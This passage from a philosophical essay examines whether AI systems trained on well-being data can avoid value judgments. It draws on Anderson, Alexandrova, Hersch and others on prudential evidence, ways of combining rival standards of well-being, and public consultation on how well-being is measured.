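The judgments may come from people outside the research team. Krys and colleagues, for example, based the weights in their index on their respondents' ideals. Martin Seligman told *The New York Times* that a therapist's job is to make people better at what they already value, not to change their values. Alexandrova (2017), in *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, answers that psychologists still choose which emotions and activities to study as possible parts of well-being. A typical dataset therefore probably contains judgments by both researchers and respondents.

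The judgments need not be moral, either, because many of them are prudential.

Finally, a value judgment can turn out to be wrong. Lonnie, Railton's dehydrated traveler, thought milk would do him good, but it made him feel worse. Railton believes in facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks. A judgment that doesn't describe such a fact could still be more than mere opinion, because it could be open to evidence and argument.

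### Whether prudential opinion is safer than moral opinion

Someone who hopes to learn ethics from facts can accept that the data contain value judgments but reply that these are prudential judgments, about what is good for a person, and that the hope was to escape *moral* opinion. A psychologist can equate well-being with life satisfaction without holding any view about promises or punishment, and a system trained on the scores would not learn one from them.

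Prudential opinion has an advantage over moral opinion as a starting point. People who are wrong about what is good for them often suffer for it, as Lonnie did, and so have a chance to notice. A moral mistake may not hurt the person who makes it. Slaveholders who believed that slavery was permissible lived comfortably on other people's labor, so they had little reason from their own experience to reconsider.

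But this advantage largely disappears when people judge what is good for others. The psychiatrists who classified homosexuality as a disorder thought they knew what was good for gay people, and their mistake harmed their patients rather than themselves. Moral views can also influence such judgments. In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2004) describes defenders of "traditional family values", who hold the prudential belief that children, and probably parents too, are best off when a couple marry for life and raise their own children in one household. The same people blame divorcing parents for selfishness, and that moral opinion probably affects their beliefs about who is better off.

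Some measures include moral judgments openly. The Flourishing AI Benchmark and the Global Flourishing Study both count good character as part of flourishing, so a system trained on either would learn from judgments about which traits are virtues.

Moral questions also return when a system gives advice or acts. In Railton's example, an elderly patient hides a worrying vital sign. Telling the doctor may well be best for the patient, but whether a machine should do so against the patient's wishes is a moral question. A system that advises a city council also has to compare gains to different people. If it tries to raise average life satisfaction, it counts an extra point for a contented resident the same as an extra point for a miserable one, and data on life satisfaction cannot show whether that is fair.

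A system that only describes how people are doing can therefore avoid most moral opinion. One that advises or acts needs some moral premises, though they may be few and widely accepted. Both start from somebody's opinion about what is good for people, and how much that matters depends on whether evidence can correct that opinion.

### Facts as evidence for values

Realists think that a thick concept can pick out a real property even though it also evaluates. "Malnourished" implies that a child's diet is bad for the child, yet a nurse can establish that one child is malnourished and would be mistaken to say the same of another.

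Realists can add that every science relies on assumptions that might be false. Anderson's example is archaeologists who use carbon dating to decide between theories about the origin of agriculture. They are entitled to take the theory behind carbon dating for granted because there is independent evidence for it. If there can be evidence for a value judgment, researchers may rely on it in the same way, and give it up if the evidence later counts against it.

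The standard objection is that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a value judgment. Anderson replies that no valid argument leads from observations to a scientific theory either, because a theory always goes beyond the evidence for it, yet this does not make scientific theories mere opinion. She argues that facts can support a value judgment without entailing it, and that emotional experiences provide such support.

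Her example is Diane, who looks forward to a career in politics and then finds life as a politician intolerable. The backbiting dispirits her, raising campaign money makes her feel compromised, and her legislative victories feel hollow. Anderson thinks these feelings are evidence that politics is not a worthwhile career for Diane, because they meet three conditions:

- *They represent the world as being a certain way.* Diane's disappointment presents her victory as an empty one, which an itch or a headache could not do.
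- *They are independent of the judgment they bear on.* Diane wanted to be a politician and expected to enjoy it, so her misery cannot simply reflect what she already believed.
- *They can be mistaken.* Diane's ally Sharon argues that one apparently symbolic victory has changed the terms of the debate. If Sharon is right, Diane's disappointment comes from taking too narrow a view, and she should discount it.

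Diane would be dogmatic to ignore all this and keep insisting that politics was right for her. Anderson thinks most people are not so dogmatic about their values. She remarks that growing up involves learning from experience that some things one valued as a child were not worth it, and millions of committed communists in Eastern Europe changed their minds after living under communism.

This is a good argument that value judgments are not mere opinion, but it is not an argument for realism. Anderson says it does not presuppose any particular theory about what value judgments mean. A philosopher who thinks value judgments only express attitudes can agree that Diane has good reason to change hers. Railton would need a further argument to show that her misery reveals a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks.

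Anderson's argument also relies on the value judgment that people's feelings are a guide to what is good for them. She would discount feelings that rest on error or confusion, or that drugs or depression have dulled. But Sen's battered housewife might understand her situation fully and still be content with it. Anyone who discounts her contentment needs some idea of what a good life is. Perhaps this is no worse than having to use our senses to check our eyesight. But it means an AI system must make an evaluation before it can treat records of people's emotions as evidence of what is good for them.

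### A study of divorce

Anderson's main case is *Separating Together*, a 1997 book by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and colleagues about families going through divorce. Other researchers had treated divorce as a trauma and a loss. Stewart's team were feminists who thought divorce could also be a chance for personal growth, and that families might need a long time to adjust.

Both views evaluate divorce, and they led to different research. Stewart's team looked for signs of psychological disturbance, as other researchers did, but they also followed families over time and asked people how they saw the changes in their lives. Seventy percent of the women thought their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many had lower incomes but were pleased with their finances because they had more control over their money. A study that recorded only income would have counted this change as a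 loss.

Anderson tests for bias by asking whether researchers' values drive them to a predetermined conclusion. A critic might suspect this of the feminists on Stewart's team, but she thinks they passed the test. For example, some children seemed to suffer from regular visits by their fathers. The team did not like this result, so they analyzed it further and found that the harm arose when the parents were still fighting, probably because regular visits meant regular arguments.

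They then decided they should be equally hard on the results they liked, such as the finding that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time. On closer analysis, mothers who had jobs before the divorce did much better if they kept working, but those who had stayed at home did worse if they went out to work.

Anderson contrasts this with the work of Judith Wallerstein, a clinical psychologist who argued that divorce scars children for life. Anderson faults Wallerstein for relying on a clinical sample, which is bound to overrepresent people who cope badly, but not for studying divorce as a loss. Stewart's team instead found families through court records. Researchers can therefore use ordinary sampling rules to catch some errors, whatever values lie behind the research.

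Research can also improve the values researchers start with. Alexandrova argues that scientists gain knowledge of values from their knowledge of facts. Developmental psychologists, for instance, believe that attachment is crucial to children's well-being because they know what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions. They needed some idea of how a child should be doing to recognize the harm. Recognizing it taught them more about what children need, which they could use in later studies.

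### When the measure limits what researchers can find

These corrections all took place within a broad idea of well-being that both sides shared. Anderson notes that there is little dispute about what illness, loss of sleep or children's behavior problems imply for well-being. It is harder to see how research could correct a standard of well-being, because the standard limits what researchers can find. A team that measured well-being only by life satisfaction scores could discover that divorce affects satisfaction less than they had thought, but they could not learn from those scores that they had overestimated the importance of satisfaction itself.

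Researchers need evidence from outside a measure to correct it. Stewart's team had this evidence because they collected people's own interpretations as well as facts about money and health. A system trained on one column of a dataset lacks such evidence. A language model might have it, since it can compare the scores with memoirs, diaries and what users tell it. If it recommended jobs that raise life satisfaction, and the people who took them kept telling it that they were miserable, it would have some reason to doubt that satisfaction is all that matters.

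The strength of that reason depends on how much misery matters, which is one of the things hedonists and life satisfaction theorists disagree about. Lonnie's feelings, health and later preferences all supported the same conclusion, so he could correct his mistake without choosing between theories of well-being.

Suppose, by contrast, that Plant's painter becomes an accountant, feels happier and regrets the change. A hedonist will take the happiness as confirmation that the change was good, and a life satisfaction theorist will take the regret as evidence that it was not. If the painter instead comes to approve of accountancy, they might have discovered that the change was good, or they might just have got used to what they chose.

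The comparison with physics is weakest here. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, points out that when scientists succeeded in measuring quantities such as temperature and electric current, the results from different instruments agreed very precisely. Better instruments have brought some findings about well-being closer together, as they did for income and daily feelings. But the five measures that Decancq and Neumann applied to the same Germans still identified largely different people as the worst off. A realist can answer that these measures record different things, as a thermometer and a barometer do, and that one of them may still be the right measure of well-being. That is possible, but we could not tell from the readings alone which one it is.

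Philosophical argument can still help us choose between standards of well-being. Many people have concluded from the experience machine thought experiment that pleasure is not the only thing that matters, and the example of a man who suddenly decides that all he cares about is being king of England is a problem for the simplest life satisfaction theory. A standard that has survived this sort of criticism has much more in its favor than one that a developer chose because the data were easy to get. Such a standard isn't mere opinion, but it remains controversial, as does the advice of any system that inherits it.

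### Keeping every standard

An AI system might avoid the controversy by keeping every standard and learning only conditional findings, in the form Nagel recommended. This works as long as the system only reports what follows from each standard. When it has to act and the standards conflict, as they did over the city council's two policies, it needs a way to combine them.

One way is to treat each standard as a hypothesis that might be true. The system could then give an option *a* the value:

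V(a) = p₁v₁(a) + p₂v₂(a) + … + pₙvₙ(a)

Here p₁ is the probability that the first standard is correct, v₁(a) is how good option a is by that standard, and so on for the others. The system chooses the option with the highest total.

The probabilities serve as weights, and the system cannot work them out from records of people's lives. A hedonist and a critic of hedonism can agree about everything that happened to the painter and still disagree about how well the painter's life went. The system also has to put the values on a common scale, which means deciding how much pleasure is worth as much as a given achievement.

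It could try a rule that needs no probabilities, but the obvious candidates have similar problems:

- *Act only when all the standards agree.* Doing nothing is also an option, and some standards may rank it very low. A council that funded neither policy would leave both unemployed and isolated people without help.
- *Follow the majority.* Suppose hedonism favors accountancy for the painter, while life satisfaction and a list that includes achievement both favor painting. Painting wins by two votes to one. If the system counts two versions of hedonism, one that averages all feelings and one that gives extra weight to the worst moments, the vote may be tied.
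- *Avoid the worst result on any standard.* The system then needs a common scale to compare disasters. The most extreme standard may also decide everything, such as one on which life without knowledge of God is a catastrophe.

Philosophers who write about public policy have run into the same difficulty. Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, argues that nobody has yet found an account that covers well-being as a whole, gives governments useful guidance, and does not rely on any theory of what well-being is.

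Among others, Hersch criticizes the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them when they know their options, can judge them competently and are trying to benefit themselves. Hausman identifies such cases using platitudes about well-being rather than a theory. Hersch objects that platitudes can also justify trusting people's reports of how they feel, or measures of their capabilities. If two measures seem trustworthy but favor different policies, the platitudes give no reason to prefer one of them.

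Hersch proposes a compromise that takes one central commitment from each family of theories. Hedonists care about experiences, preference theorists about what a person endorses, and objective-list theorists about what really happens. Policymakers could therefore treat well-being as made up of endorsed experiences of real things. He compares this to three friends who agree to watch volleyball on television because one loves ball games, another dislikes physical contact, and the third prefers team sports.

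In *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, Hersch argues that people can agree on an account of well-being more easily for policy than in philosophy, because less is at issue. That seems right, but his compromise still has drawbacks. Something must be experienced to count toward well-being, but the experience need not be pleasant, so the painter's miserable days in the studio could count as good for the painter. The account also excludes a scientist's greatest success if the scientist never learns that the research led to a cure. Hersch thinks this is reasonable, and he offers the account as useful rather than true, but someone who thinks achievement matters in itself would give up a great deal by accepting it.

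A system that gives weight to many standards is less likely to make a terrible mistake than one that gives all its weight to a single standard. The weights don't have to be arbitrary, because philosophers can give reasons for taking some theories more seriously than others. But a system that acts on those weights is still acting on a view about what is good for people, even if no single theory describes that view.

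### Asking the people concerned

Alexandrova would not make scientists wait for philosophers to agree. She thinks research on well-being can be objective if researchers deal with its value judgments in the right way, and she proposes three rules:

1. *Make the value judgments explicit.* Often one sentence in the methods section is enough. Sometimes it takes more work. For example, one index of child well-being combines figures such as infant mortality, vaccination and school attendance. Nobody thinks these figures *are* child well-being, but researchers seldom explain what is.
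2. *Check whether the finding is robust.* If it holds on all the main standards, researchers can stop there.
3. *If it is not robust, consult the people concerned.* These include scholars of well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use it and a representative sample of the people it will affect. They would hear the case for each definition and try to agree on one.

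The last rule borrows from deliberative polling, in which members of the public discuss a policy with help from experts, and the organizers compare the participants' views before and after. If people change their minds for good reasons, that is another sign that their views were more than mere opinion.

Alexandrova's main example is "What matters to you?", a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office published a set of possible measures and asked the public whether anything was missing, whether each area had the right scope, and whether objective and subjective measures were properly balanced. The final set included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, along with objective measures such as life expectancy and educational achievement. The office has since revised its indicators.

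She thinks this honest effort arguably meets her standard. But it was less demanding than the discussions she proposes. People mostly took part through an online questionnaire, which the office advertised on its website, in letters and at public events, so respondents were probably not typical of the population. An online form also gives people little chance to hear each other's reasons. The office handled expert disagreement by including as many items as was practical. This was fair to everyone, but it left open what the government should do when the indicators conflict.

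Smaller projects can involve people more closely. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) describe three options for researchers who study a thick concept such as well-being. Researchers can redefine it as a technical term, make the value judgment themselves or share the judgment with the people it affects. Alexandrova and Fabian recommend sharing it, especially when governments may use the results to change people's lives. They point out that life satisfaction researchers often call their measure democratic, yet nobody asks respondents whether it fairly represents their idea of well-being.

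Alexandrova and Fabian tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in sudden financial hardship. Its staff and people who had used its services helped define "thriving" and choose the questions for measuring it. This can improve a measure as well as make it fairer. People who have suddenly lost their income may notice from experience that a question is about the wrong thing, and so can provide the outside evidence that researchers need to correct a standard.

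Ohnesorge doubts that researchers can fit measures to people's values in this way and still measure anything precisely. The Rossi–Forel scale, which seismologists once used, graded earthquakes on ten levels, using criteria such as "general panic" and "great disaster". There was no reason to think the steps between levels were equal. According to Ohnesorge, seismologists found a properly quantitative scale only when they set aside what mattered to the public and relied on theory. If well-being is similar, measures fitted to each community's values may produce numbers that nobody can meaningfully add or average.

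This is a serious problem for an AI system that learns by minimizing squared error, because squared error counts the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. Alexandrova shares some of this worry. In the 3:16 interview *On the Science of Wellbeing*, she doubts that existing scales have equal steps or that one person's 5 means the same as another's.

But seismology is a doubtful guide to how far researchers should defer to people's values. An earthquake's physical size doesn't depend on what anyone cares about, but a measure that ignored what is good for people would not measure well-being, however precise it was.

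The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argued more broadly in 2015 that a government's well-being policies should promote what the intended beneficiaries see as good for themselves, which might be pleasure for one person and excellence for another. They call this *pragmatic subjectivism*. It is a rule for governments, not a theory of well-being, so an official could follow it while believing that many citizens are mistaken about their own good.

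Hersch considers this the most promising attempt to do without a theory, but he raises two objections. First, governments would have to separate people's values about their own well-being from their other values. If a father cares most about his daughter's success, for example, it is unclear whether her success is part of his own good or just something he wants for her. Haybron and Tiberius leave such cases as a practical matter for later, but Hersch thinks deciding them requires a view of what well-being is.

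Second, Haybron and Tiberius say that people's values tend not to be radically mistaken. Hersch replies that nobody can know this without a standard for what is good for people, and their proposal was meant to work without one. Where all the main theories agree, for instance that health is usually good for people, a government could follow any of them and would not need pragmatic subjectivism. Where the theories disagree, the government has no evidence that its citizens are right.

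Hersch's second objection weakens the claim that citizens' values are good evidence of what is good for them, but it does much less damage to Haybron and Tiberius's other argument, which appeals to respect. Perhaps governments should not impose a view of the good life on people who reject it, even if the view is correct. That is a moral argument, so anyone who relies on it justifies using a disputed prudential judgment by appealing to a moral one, as Diener did when he defended letting people define well-being for themselves.

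Consultation can give people good reason to accept a measure, but it does not make the measure's standard of well-being correct either. In the interview, Alexandrova describes objectivity as a property of a well-designed, inclusive process, and grants that this definition will not satisfy anyone who wants objectivity to mean freedom from values.

In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, a sympathetic review of Alexandrova's 2017 book, Lorraine Besser suspects that some readers will think Alexandrova reaches one conclusion too quickly: "Where philosophy gives out, politics should step in." Politics also needs its own moral judgments. Alexandrova writes that the resulting consensus deserves trust at least from people who have been heard and "whose views are admissible in a democracy", and deciding which views are admissible takes a moral judgment.

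AI developers could follow all three of her rules by publishing the training target, testing whether the system's advice changes under other standards, and consulting the people who will use it. Consultation would be harder for them than for a statistics office, which knows whose well-being it is measuring. A company whose system advises people in many countries would have to decide whom to ask, how to count their answers, and what the system should tell those who disagree with the result.
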